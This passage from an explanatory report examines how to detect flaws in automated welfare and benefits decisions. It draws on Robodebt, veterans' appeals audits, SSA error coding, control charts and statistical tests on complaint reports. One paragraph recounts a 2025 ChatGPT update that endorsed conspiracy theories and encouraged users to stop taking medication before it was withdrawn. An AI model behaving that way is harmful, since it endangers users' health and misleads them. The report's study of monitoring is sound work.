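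The question also reached Renée Leon, who became head of Human Services in September 2017, when the scheme was already running. When Musolino told her about another of Carney's rulings in early 2018, Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not. The Royal Commission considered it reasonable for Leon to rely on that answer. A monitoring report would have prompted the same question, and Leon would probably have put it to the same lawyer.

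Officials also had evidence from outside the tribunal that averaging was unreliable, including the 2014 legal advice and the comparison with manual calculations. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister about the wrong debts that averaging produced. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford said he had warned about averaging in 2017. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised her concerns with managers in 2016 and emailed the department's then head, Kathryn Campbell, in January 2017. But the government expected the wider package of measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and officials were under pressure to deliver those savings.

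The Royal Commission found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of legal basis. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that only two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for Cabinet. Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency found that the other four, including Campbell, Musolino and the former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

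The two sets of findings are partly compatible, because officials can ignore what they know without meeting the legal definition of corruption. But they conflict on some people's motives. For example, the Royal Commission had found that Musolino dishonestly held back advice. The later findings make it harder to attribute the whole episode to a conspiracy, but they do not change the record of which warnings reached the two departments and when.

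Better monitoring alone would therefore probably not have stopped Robodebt, because it would have given officials information that several of them already had. Monitoring by an outside body that published its results might have achieved much more, because the department could ignore each defeat only while few people knew how many there were. The recommendation of May 2018 suggests that officials expected publicity to damage the scheme. Where managers want to find faults, an internal list of adverse rulings might be enough.

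### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important first-tier rulings and making sure senior officials hear about them. In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. The new tribunal's president must publish any decision that he or she considers legally significant or important for government policy, and must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases. The tribunal can also compel an agency to attend a hearing.

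The president can send a case that raises a wider issue to a new Guidance and Appeals Panel, and most other members must take the panel's rulings into account in similar cases. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that had lost its funding in 2015. The council can investigate systemic problems, and its reports are tabled in Parliament. When the president refers a problem, the agency concerned has three months to report to the council on what it has done.

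Before the law took effect, Kyrou, who became the new tribunal's president, argued that these powers would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. After Carney's ruling, the president could have sent the next averaging case to the panel and published the result. Kyrou acknowledged that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. This is a serious gap, given what the department did in *Masterton*, although the president could still have published Carney's decision and alerted ministers.

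The first use of the new powers also concerned how officials assigned earnings to fortnights. In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the department had apparently counted one person's income in the wrong benefit periods. Officials suspended recovery of the affected debts, and Carney thought they did so reasonably quickly. In December the new tribunal's president issued a notice about the ruling, his first notice of a systemic issue. The council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry.

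The tribunal did not detect a fault in another system, which automatically cancelled the payments of jobseekers who failed to meet certain requirements. From April 2022, these cancellations did not comply with the law. Officials eventually discovered this themselves and paused the cancellations.

The tribunal has also published few of its decisions. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. Those may be enough if it chose the right ones, but outsiders cannot easily check. Second-tier hearings in welfare cases used to be public but are now private, so the public depends more heavily on which decisions the tribunal chooses to publish.

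Carney concludes that the reforms have restored adequate remedies for individuals but neglected measures against systemic harm. He credits the tribunal's new powers but calls them insufficient because so few wrong decisions reach it. Carney ruled against the scheme and campaigned against it, so he is not a neutral observer. But the unlawful cancellations support his view, since they continued for years without a referral from the tribunal.

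The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider creating a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists this recommendation as accepted but not yet fully implemented. From 10 December 2026, organisations will have to state in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people, but they will not have to explain how the programs work. Under such a rule, a claimant in 2016 could have learned that software had calculated the debt, but not that it had divided a year's pay by 26.

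## Auditing a random sample of decisions

An auditing body like the one the Royal Commission recommended could draw decisions at random, without waiting for anyone to appeal. It could then decide each case again from independent evidence and count how many of the original decisions were wrong. This is a random-sample audit, the simplest form of aggregate monitoring.

Suppose an auditor draws 400 of the invented benefit office's 10,000 refusals. Clerks' typing caused 200 mistakes and the misreading of tax refunds caused 2,000, so the true error rate is 22%, and the auditor should find about 88 wrong refusals. If p is the share of errors in the sample and n is the number of files, the usual 95% margin of error is:

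margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The margin here is 4.1 percentage points, so the auditor would put the error rate between about 18% and 26%. About 95% of audits done this way would produce a range that contains the true rate. In the earlier example, appeals alone narrowed the error rate only to between 1.8% and 98.8%.

The audit does better because every refusal has the same 4% chance of selection, whether the applicant appealed, gave up or never received the letter. People like DiJuana Davis, whose notices TennCare sent to the wrong address, would appear in the sample in proportion to their numbers. A sample of 400 files gives nearly the same precision for ten million decisions as for 10,000. At half an hour a file, the audit would take 200 hours, compared with 5,000 for checking every refusal. Collecting bank statements and other outside evidence would take additional time.

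The sample can only represent the list the auditor draws it from. An audit of payments will find overpayments but no wrongful refusals, and an audit of refusals will miss people who abandoned their applications before the office made a decision.

### How many files it takes to find a flaw

If a flaw affects a share f of decisions, a randomly chosen file has a 1 − f chance of being unaffected, and n files have a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of all being unaffected. Setting that to 5% gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one affected case:

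n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f) ≈ 3 ÷ f

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − f) is close to −f when f is small.

| Share of decisions affected | Files for a 95% chance of at least one case | Files for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,294 |

The refund error affects 20% of the invented office's refusals, so 14 files would probably include one. Rare flaws are much harder to find. For a flaw that affects one decision in 5,000, the formula gives about 15,000 files, more than the 10,000 refusals the office makes in a year. That figure is too high for an office this small, because the formula allows for drawing the same file twice, which an auditor would not do. The auditor would still have to check about 7,800 refusals for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two affected.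 In a national system with a million decisions a year, a flaw that affects 0.1% of them harms 1,000 people, and an audit of 299 files would miss it about three times in four.

An auditor may also draw files affected by a flaw without recognising the pattern. Suppose a flaw causes errors in 1% of decisions and typing slips cause errors in another 2%. A sample of 299 files will contain about nine errors, three of them from the flaw. An auditor who marks each file only as right or wrong will report an error rate of 3%, which looks like ordinary carelessness. To notice that three of the nine errors have the same cause, the auditor has to record why each decision was wrong, and someone has to compare the reasons. The table therefore also shows the larger samples needed to find three affected files, although an auditor who can see the program's calculation may need only one.

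All of these figures assume that the auditor recognises every error. The official in the earlier example, who checked income on the same screen as the software, caught 80% of typing errors but only 5% of refund errors. If the official audited 400 files this way, the estimated error rate would be about 2.6%, with a margin of 1.6 points, when the true rate is 22%. A larger sample would narrow the margin, but the estimate would still be far too low. If an auditor recognises a share d of the affected cases, f × d replaces f in the formula. For the refund error, that is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, so the official would need 299 files instead of 14 to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one.

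### Sampling small groups separately

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 refusals involve an overseas pension, and a flaw has made 30 of those 100 wrong. The error rate among the other 9,900 is 2%. A simple random sample of 300 would contain about three of the pension refusals and would have a 40% chance of containing none of the 30 that the flaw made wrong.

A stratified sample avoids this by dividing the decisions into groups and drawing from each group separately. If the auditor draws 50 pension files and 250 others, about 15 of the 50 will be wrong, which is hard to overlook. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor must then weight each group by its real size:

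(100 × 30% + 9,900 × 2%) ÷ 10,000 = 2.28%

Pooling the 300 files without weights would give 6.7%, because the sample deliberately contains too many pension cases.

An overall accuracy rate can hide frequent errors in one type of decision, as an example from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows. The department's inspector general, VA OIG (2026), sampled claims in which staff had rated a joint disability as too slight for compensation. It estimated that staff had wrongly assessed painful movement in 32,000 of 64,000 such decisions, and that 12,000 of these errors had cost veterans at least $45 million. The department completed 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025 and has since reported an accuracy of 94.02%, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. Both results can be right because the 64,000 decisions are about 2% of a year's claims. A random sample of 300 claims would include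 about six of these decisions, perhaps three of them wrongly assessed.

Stratification requires someone to guess which groups deserve attention. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) included extra claims involving high blood pressure because early findings suggested that these were riskier. The benefits agency objected to the idea that such claims were more prone to error. The inspector general replied that it had not concluded this and had drawn the extra claims to test the suspicion. An auditor who did not suspect a problem with overseas pensions would have no reason to draw 50 of those files.

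### A programme that samples refusals

The United States has audited random samples of unemployment benefit payments for decades, through a programme now called Benefit Accuracy Measurement. Each state draws cases every week, and trained investigators reconstruct each claim using facts they verify themselves. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, the ten states with the smallest workloads sample 360 payments a year and the others sample 480.

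Since August 2001 the programme has also sampled denials. States draw 150 of each of three kinds: monetary (the claimant's past earnings), separation (how the job ended) and nonseparation (other matters, such as whether the claimant is available for work). The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) set dates for completing both the paid and the denied samples for 2025.

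Based on these samples, *Workers Denied* (2025), a report by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), which campaigns for workers, found that between 9% and 19% of all denials over the previous ten years were improper. The average can again hide large differences between states. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) gives a national error rate of 17.68% for monetary denials in 2020, but 45.01% in New Mexico and 1% or less at the bottom of the range. With 150 files, New Mexico's figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so its rate was clearly far above the national average.

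Investigators also record what caused each error, who was responsible and what the agency had already done about it. The Department of Labor describes the programme as a tool for identifying systemic errors as well as measuring accuracy. The form for denied claims records whether the claimant appealed and the result, so the programme collects the data needed to measure how many wrongly refused people appeal. Offices without such an audit can only assume this number.

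A sample of 150 of a state's monetary denials has a 78% chance of including at least one case of a flaw that affects 1% of them, but only a 14% chance if the flaw affects 0.1%. The programme's investigators also look only at the issue on which the state refused the claim. In the 2024 figures, they did not interview the claimant in 56% of monetary denials, 50% of separation denials and 41% of nonseparation denials, compared with 19% of payments. Wage records may settle many monetary cases without an interview, but a dispute about why someone left a job is harder to resolve from the employer's account alone.

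The investigators also base their findings on the state's law and its official written policies. If a written policy misstates the law, an investigator could count a refusal that followed the policy as correct.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals from veterans the VA has refused benefits, ran a random-sample audit for years with very little effect on its decisions. The Board selected 5 to 10% of judges' draft decisions at random and sent them to a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The Board wanted to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases that the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims sent back.

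Because selection was random, the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have differed only in whether they were reviewed. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used the random selection as a natural experiment covering nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. If the review had removed the errors that mattered to the court, veterans would have appealed fewer of the reviewed decisions, or the court would have sent fewer of them back. They found no appreciable effect on either outcome, and their estimates were precise enough that a small sample does not explain the result.

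The Board reported an accuracy rate of 91 to 95%. But when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed them or sent them back about three-quarters of the time, Ho and David Marcus write in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, which could explain that contrast. In 2023 the Board said that more than 92% of its decisions went unappealed. If the court returned 80% of the remaining 8%, it would have found fault with 6.4% of all decisions, which is consistent with 93.6% accuracy if every unappealed decision was sound. A fairer test compares the attorneys and the court on the same decisions. Ho and Marcus report that the attorneys identified defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate, and veterans' choices about which decisions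 to appeal cannot explain that difference.

Ho and colleagues conclude that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because meeting its accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. Each additional error the attorneys recorded would have lowered the accuracy figure that the Board presented to Congress. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* describes the Board's way of counting errors as extremely deferential. David Ames, who co-wrote the study, had run the review office and came to suspect that "our work was not benefiting veterans". His inside knowledge makes the explanation more credible, though he was also a critic of the programme. The finding about appeals and remands does not depend on his testimony.

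The Board had also changed its definition of an error. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had criticised the Board's measure as too strict because it counted formatting faults that would never lead the court to return a case (GAO 2002). A GAO follow-up reported that the Board then stopped counting errors that could not lead to a return. This brought the attorneys' written definition closer to the court's standard, so the gap that Ho and colleagues later found must have come largely from how the attorneys applied it.

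### What the Board did with its errors

The Board still samples its draft decisions. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) found that reviewers looked only for "undebatable" errors, out of respect for judges' discretion. They could tell a judge about an error only if a majority of the reviewing attorneys and their chief agreed. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts (8.1%) decided under the Board's newer procedure. From this, GAO estimated that between 1,620 and 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under that procedure may have contained an error.

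The statistics were sound, but the Board had not fully analysed the causes of the errors. The most common error, at 31% of the total, was sending a case back to the benefits agency unnecessarily. Officials suspected that judges were applying rules from the old appeals procedure to cases under the new one. If so, several judges were making the same systematic error, but nobody had formally studied it. Errors about the Board's jurisdiction fell from about 20% of the total to 4% in 2022, and officials did not know why. The Board had also lost the original error counts for two of the four years GAO examined.

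The court sent back over 80% of the decisions it reviewed between 2019 and 2022, at least in part. About three-quarters of the recorded reasons concerned inadequate explanations. The Board replied that this ground is subjective and that lawyers for the two sides agree to most of these returns without a judge's ruling. The court reverses only one or two dozen decisions outright each year. These are good reasons not to count every returned case as a wrong refusal. But an office that believes its critics are using the wrong standard has more reason to study the cases, which the Board had not done systematically.

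GAO contrasted this with the Social Security Administration, which had used "heat maps" of judges' errors to see whether many judges made the same mistake or only one did. The Board rejected a recommendation to study consistency between its own judges, saying that forced consistency would threaten their independence. GAO answered that it wanted a study, and that judges would remain free to differ.

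Since then the Board has improved its record-keeping more than its analysis. In December 2024 it adopted written procedures for calculating the rate, now called the quality assurance rate, and began asking judges to say within ten days whether they would correct an error. GAO has closed its recommendations on those two points. As of March 2025, GAO's recommendations on causes and consistency were still open, although the Board had hired a consultant to plan its work on causes. The *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill introduced in the House in December 2025, would require the Board to identify in its annual report the factors that contribute to cases being sent back.

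### Checking software against its own rules

An audit of software can fail in the same way as the Board attorneys' review of human judges. Since May 2020, the VA's benefits agency has used a program to decide some claims from the families of veterans who died of service-related conditions. The program can grant a claim and send the letter without human involvement, and staff handle any claim it cannot grant. The office that wrote the program's rules also has a separate quality checklist for automated claims. According to VA OIG, that checklist mainly covered whether the program had read the data correctly, followed its rules or made a wrong decision because of a defect. It did not focus on the legal and procedural requirements that the checklist for human decisions covered.

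A reviewer using such a checklist could pass every file in a random sample even if the rules themselves were wrong. The inspector general instead checked a stratified sample against the law and the agency's manual, and estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated decisions from September 2023 to August 2024 had at least one deficiency in the decision or its letter. Most of the grants were still justified, and many of the deficiencies were problems such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. But at least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. Some of these payments went to people whose eligibility nobody had verified.

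In an earlier audit of automated burial benefits, VA OIG estimated from a sample of 150 claims that 83% contained an error. MeriTalk reported that families were underpaid on about 2,000 of the 12,500 claims, by $1.9 million in total. VA OIG's *Delays in Pension Automation Updates* (2025) attributes some of the faulty transport payments to late software updates. A reviewer who checked those claims against the outdated rules would have found that the program had followed them.

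In March 2025, the inspector general told the benefits agency about the problems with death claims. That month, the agency removed from its manual the requirement to give a detailed written explanation of each decision, one of the requirements the program had been failing. The change applied to both human and automated decisions. The agency still had a legal duty to summarise the evidence. The auditors sampled another 20 automated decisions from September and October 2025 and found similar errors.

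## Finding patterns in appeals, complaints and reports

Auditing a random sample requires paying staff to re-decide hundreds of files. Appeals provide some of the same evidence at little extra cost, because a reviewer has already decided whether each original decision was wrong. Appealed cases are not representative, since people choose whether to appeal. But the hypothetical benefit office would receive about 140 appeals a year from people whose tax refunds the software had misread, and someone who compared those files would probably notice what they had in common.

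### What to record about each correction

Comparing the files is practical only if reviewers record more than who won. If a reviewer finds that the software counted a tax refund as monthly income, for example, a useful record would include the reason for the reversal, the software version, the source of the income figure and the relevant features of the case, such as the refund.

The ground of each appeal lets an official count similar errors, which is far more informative than counting successful appeals, as the calculation with Bayes' rule showed. The system version helps the office work out when the flaw was introduced. If every refund error comes from version 4.2, the office knows which decisions to re-examine. If the errors occur under all versions but only in files with income data from the tax authority, the fault is more likely in the data. The features of the case help the office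 find other people with the same problem, including those who never objected.

The office also needs to record these features for decisions that nobody challenged. If 20% of successful appeals involve a tax refund, that is worrying if only 8% of all applicants have had one, but not if 20% have. The office should also record the corrections it makes voluntarily as carefully as those a tribunal orders. The invented office corrects about 750 refusals a year, only 300 of them on a tribunal's orders, so an official who studied only tribunal rulings would miss 60% of the corrections.

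A fixed list of grounds makes counting easy, but reviewers can choose only from the errors that someone thought to list. They can also record a reason that is true but leaves out the underlying cause, as could have happened in Skai Anders's case at TennCare.

### How the Social Security Appeals Council coded its errors

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) built a system of this kind for decisions made by human judges. Its Appeals Council reviews rulings on disability claims and can change a ruling or send it back to the judge (a remand). *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) describes how the Council came to use what it saw in those cases. Ray was a senior member of the Council and was central to the work, so he was partly assessing his own project.

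For years the Council's remands had little effect on the judges. Members noticed that the most common reasons for remands hardly changed, but without figures they could not change policy significantly. In March 2008 the Council began to record its findings in a structured form. Members had drawn a decision tree of the steps that agency policy requires, with about 2,000 possible outcomes. Reviewers choose the relevant questions from a set of more than 500 and answer them to record whether the judge followed those steps. The Council revises the questions twice a year, so fewer errors are missed because nobody had thought to list them. In 2009 it also began to record the reasons that federal courts gave for sending cases back.

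These records were the source of the heat maps that GAO later cited as an example to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. If one judge kept making an error, the Council could send that judge a training module about it. If nearly all judges had trouble with the same policy, the policy was probably unclear. *The Social Security Administration's Appeals Council Workloads* (2022), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that the data led to changes in regulations, including a 2016 rule intended to make hearings more uniform across the country. Such a change affects every later claimant, whether or not they appeal.

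When the figures show an anomaly, the Council can order a "focused review", in which attorneys examine 60 or more cases with that anomaly and report to senior managers. Unlike in an ordinary appeal, the Council does not change the outcome of those cases, even if it finds they were wrongly decided.

From 2011 to 2014, the Council also drew random samples of 3,692 to 7,074 cases a year, mostly awards. When Ray and Lubbers wrote, it had not yet sampled refusals that nobody had appealed, but hoped to. Those cases would include people who were wrongly refused and gave up.

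### Whether the errors became rarer

The Council sent back 21.8% of the cases it dealt with in fiscal year 2010 and 14.3% in 2014. This is weak evidence of better decisions, because the Council might have become more lenient. The federal courts provide an outside check. Their remands fell from 49.5% of new court cases in 2010 to 37.2% in 2013, which suggests a real improvement, but rose to 47.4% in 2014.

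The gains did not last. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General, the Council's remand rate fell to 10.4% in 2017 but was back at 14.6% in 2020. The courts' remand rate averaged 48% from 2014 to 2020, close to where it had been for decades. The same four reasons for remand were among the courts' five most common in every year from 2016 to 2020, and Council members had noticed a similar unchanging list before 2008. In fiscal year 2022, after more than a decade of recording the courts' reasons, the agency set up a committee to analyse them and propose improvements.

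Some of this may be beyond the agency's control, since Ray and Lubbers found that district courts differ widely in how they apply its policies. Still, the history suggests that categorizing errors makes them easier to find but does much less to ensure that anyone corrects them.

Council staff later built a program called Insight, which reads the text of a ruling and flags contradictions and possible breaches of policy. Judges and the staff who draft their rulings can use it to correct mistakes before the claimant receives a decision. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Superiors returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work, compared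 with 21.5% of the non-users' cases. Use was voluntary, so more careful analysts may have been more likely to choose it. The auditors could not tell whether Insight had reduced remands, because the agency had tracked too little information.

In January 2026 the Social Security Administration announced that its hearings system would track each case through the Appeals Council's final action and cover quality reviews and court-ordered actions. Linking these stages should make it easier to trace an error back to the decision where it began.

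### Comparing who reports with who is affected

The Council's method needs trained reviewers to examine every case. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that can use reports nobody has examined, because it looks only at who sends them. An official first lists the groups to test, which may overlap, and finds each group's share of the population that the system affects. As reports come in, the official compares the two shares for each group:

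ratio = share of reports ÷ share of population

If 8% of the invented office's applicants have had a tax refund but 20% of appeals come from them, the ratio is 2.5. A high ratio can mean that the system harms the group more often, or that its members are quicker to report. In fact it is the product of the two:

ratio = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group sends per harmed member, divided by the average number. If relative reporting is at most b and the ratio is at least β, it follows that:

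relative risk ≥ β ÷ b

Dai and colleagues give an example in which no group over-reports by more than 25%, so b is 1.25. If a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4.

Suppose the system harms 400 people in a population of 20,000 and receives 200 reports, or 0.5 per person harmed. A group of 2,000 sends 35 of the reports, so 10% of the population sends 17.5% of the reports, a ratio of 1.75. If the group sends 25% more reports per person harmed than average, its rate is 0.625, and the system harmed 56 of its members (35 ÷ 0.625). That is 2.8% of the group, compared with 2% of the population.

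### Testing after every report

An official who waits for 1,000 reports and tests once can use an ordinary significance test. But the purpose is to notice harm early, so the official wants to check after every report, and each check is another chance for a coincidence to look like a pattern. A sequential test allows for this by setting a higher bar. In the simpler of the two tests that Dai and colleagues propose, the official counts the reports from a group and flags it when the count exceeds:

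t·β·m + C·√(2.07·t·ln(k·(2 + log₂ t)² ÷ a))

Here t is the number of reports so far, m is the group's share of the population, k is the number of groups and a is the acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first term is the count we would expect if the group's ratio were exactly β. The second term allows for chance, with (2 + log₂ t)² adjusting for the repeated checks and k for the number of groups. If C is ½, the guarantee holds however few reports there are. A smaller value, √(βm(1 − βm)), raises alarms sooner, but the guarantee is then only approximate and the official should ignore the first few dozen reports.

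Suppose the invented office tests 50 groups with β at 1.5 and accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm. If 20% of appeals come from people with tax refunds, the count should cross the line after about 370 appeals with the smaller C, or about 900 with C at ½. The office receives 700 appeals a year, so the test with the smaller C would take a little over six months. By then the flaw would have caused more than 1,000 wrongful refusals, but without a test it might continue for years.

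The other test works like a series of bets. The official starts with an imaginary £1 for each group and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group. The odds would be fair if the group's ratio were exactly β, which for people with tax refunds corresponds to 12% of appeals. With the largest bet the method allows, an appeal from the group multiplies the money by 1.88 and any other appeal multiplies it by 0.88. If the group's true share is 12% or less, the official cannot expect to make money, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £500 is at most 1 in 500. If the official tests 50 groups and flags any that reach £500, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. In general, the official flags a group when the logarithm of its money passes ln(k ÷ a).

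If the true share is 20%, the money grows by about 2.4% per appeal and reaches £500 after about 260 appeals. Because the growth is exponential, testing many more groups requires relatively few extra appeals. With a million groups, the target would be £10 million, which the official would reach after about 670 appeals.

### Heart inflammation and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database, and the groups were 29 combinations of age and sex. In every version, the first alarm was for men aged 18 to 29. It came after 34 to 111 reports, between 22 February and 20 April 2021, depending on the test and on whether β was 2, 2.5 or 3. Alarms for boys aged 12 to 17 followed between 8 May and 6 June. Regulators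 extended the vaccine to children aged 12 to 15 around 10 May.

Later research confirmed that young men were most affected, so the tests identified the right group, apparently with less data than researchers had needed. But Dai and colleagues ran the tests afterwards, on reports they had already filtered for myocarditis. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, as doctors who published case studies did. An official monitoring hundreds of symptoms would have had to correct for testing all of them.

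Their second experiment was harder. It used 2019 data on about 183,000 people whose mortgage applications three large American lenders had refused. The tests looked for groups whose members often had a healthy ratio of debt to income but were refused anyway, among 115 combinations of race, sex and age. Nobody had actually filed reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about who would complain. With the betting test, the average number of reports before the first alarm was:

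| Threshold β | Applicants with healthy finances report most | Everyone refused reports | Applicants with poor finances report most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 519 | 403 |
| 1.4 | 1,542 | 1,073 | 718 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 2,714 | 1,688 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 9,977 | 4,629 |

Raising the threshold β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test 11 to 26 times slower. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it later, which is mathematically valid.

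The first group flagged had an average relative risk between 1.65 and 1.98, so the alarms generally pointed to real differences, even though some groups over-reported by far more than the guarantee allowed, up to 2.7 times the average when applicants with poor finances reported most. However, the experiment measures how many of a group's applicants were both healthy by this measure and refused. A group with unusually many healthy applicants would therefore score high even if lenders treated it the same as other groups.

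### What the ratio can miss

The weak point of the method is b, because how much more readily one group complains than another cannot be estimated from reports alone. If a group might over-report by 100% instead of 25%, a ratio of 1.75 means only that its relative risk is at least 0.875, so the group could be suffering less harm than average. A campaign or an advice centre can also cause a burst of reports from one group when the software hasn't changed.

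Under-reporting is worse for the people harmed, because it keeps their group from being flagged. If a flaw harms a group twice as often as average but its members report harm half as often, the ratio is exactly 1, the same as if there were no disparity. TennCare's misdirected letters probably had this effect. The absence of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a group is unharmed, though a flag is still a reason to investigate.

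The results also depend on which population the appeals are compared with. The refund error causes extra refusals among people who have had refunds. If the office compared appeals with refusals, and everyone who was refused appealed equally often, the ratio would be about 1 and would not reveal the flaw. Comparing appeals with applications would reveal it, but would also flag groups that the law excludes for good reason, such as people with large savings. Counting only successful appeals would remove many of those false leads, but would fail in a case like Horizon, where reviewers relied on the faulty system and rejected valid complaints. When reviewers may share the error, the full set of complaints is better evidence than the ones they upheld.

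The test can also flag only the groups on its list. These need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest that a group could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine, and an office could similarly test everyone whose income figure came from a particular database. But if the office's records do not distinguish tax refunds from wages, it cannot list people who received refunds as a group, so the test will not flag that group. The test also takes longer to flag a small group than a large one with the same ratio.

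### Reports from outside the appeals system

Many people who would never appeal might still fill in a short form. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose letting anyone affected by an AI system report a bad experience with it. An organisation would combine the reports over time and decide in advance what pattern would make it act.

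Dai and colleagues compare two American databases to show why the last two steps matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint it receives to the company concerned, which must respond, so the complaints go through something close to case-by-case review even though they sit in one database. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from analysing those complaints together, although academics have found worrying patterns in them. Officials who run VAERS look for vaccine side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

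A public count of reports would also help the people who make them. A published total of complaints about Horizon would have shown subpostmasters that others were having problems with it too.

As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no public system for AI that met their definition and was in mainstream use. The closest example they describe comes from a hospital system, where clinicians comment on software that writes up medical appointments. Researchers grouped the comments by subject and found types of error that could endanger patients. Clinicians differed in how they gave feedback, and the analysis did not yet correct for those differences.

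Who runs such a system affects what it can achieve. A developer can fix the software but may ignore or hide the findings. The department behind Robodebt, for example, kept averaging incomes even though it already had a list of adverse rulings. An outside group can publish the findings, but it often lacks data on the affected population and may run out of money.

### Flaws that harm everyone equally

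If software underpays every claimant by £5 a week, and all groups complain equally often, each group's share of complaints will match its share of the population. The ratio of the two shares will be 1 for every group, so comparing groups will not reveal the underpayment.

The content of complaints may still reveal the flaw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. The problem seemed to affect all kinds of users, so a comparison between groups would probably have missed it, but the posts described the same behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. Dai and colleagues point out that the problem was easy to illustrate and often funny, which helped the posts spread. A less striking error, such as a £5 underpayment, would attract much less attention.

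An office can also introduce new software gradually, so that a universal flaw shows up as a difference between groups. If half of claimants, chosen at random, move to the new version and 70% of complaints come from them, the ratio for that half is 1.4. Because the halves are chosen at random, they are unlikely to differ much in how readily they complain, though some people may complain simply because something has changed. If everyone moves at once, the office can only compare the number of complaints before and after, using tools such as control charts.

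Neither comparison can reveal a flaw that has affected everyone since the first day. If claimants don't know what they should receive, they may not complain. Someone has to work out the correct payment independently to find that error, but a small random sample of files would be enough.

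## Comparing outcomes with a baseline

An office can also look for problems in figures it already collects, such as the number of applications it refuses each week, without waiting for complaints. Staff estimate what the figure should be when the system works properly, and investigate if the actual figure moves too far from that baseline. It is hard to decide how far is too far because weekly counts vary by chance.

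### Control charts

Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for this purpose in manufacturing. An official plots a figure at regular intervals and draws limits three standard deviations above and below its average. As Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues explain in *Bristol, Shipman, and clinical governance*, points between the limits reflect common causes, the ordinary variation of a stable process. A point outside the limits suggests a special cause.

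Suppose the invented benefit office handles 600 applications a week, 50 weeks a year, and refuses 160 of them in an average week. A new version of the software then misreads tax refunds and adds 40 wrongful refusals a week, or 2,000 a year. If every application had the same 26.7% chance of refusal before the change, the standard deviation of the weekly count is √(600 × 0.267 × 0.733), or 10.8, and the limits are about 128 and 192. With the flaw, refusals average 200 a week. The count will then exceed the upper limit in about three weeks out of four, and there is a 93% chance of an alarm within two weeks, after about 80 wrongful refusals. Comparing groups of appellants took at least six months to reveal the same flaw.

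If nothing has changed, the count should fall outside the limits in about one week in 370. But real counts vary more than this formula allows, because applications surge when a large employer closes and drop at Christmas. Mohammed and colleagues note that Shewhart's limits measure how a process varies over time, so the office should estimate them from its own past weeks.

### Cumulative sums

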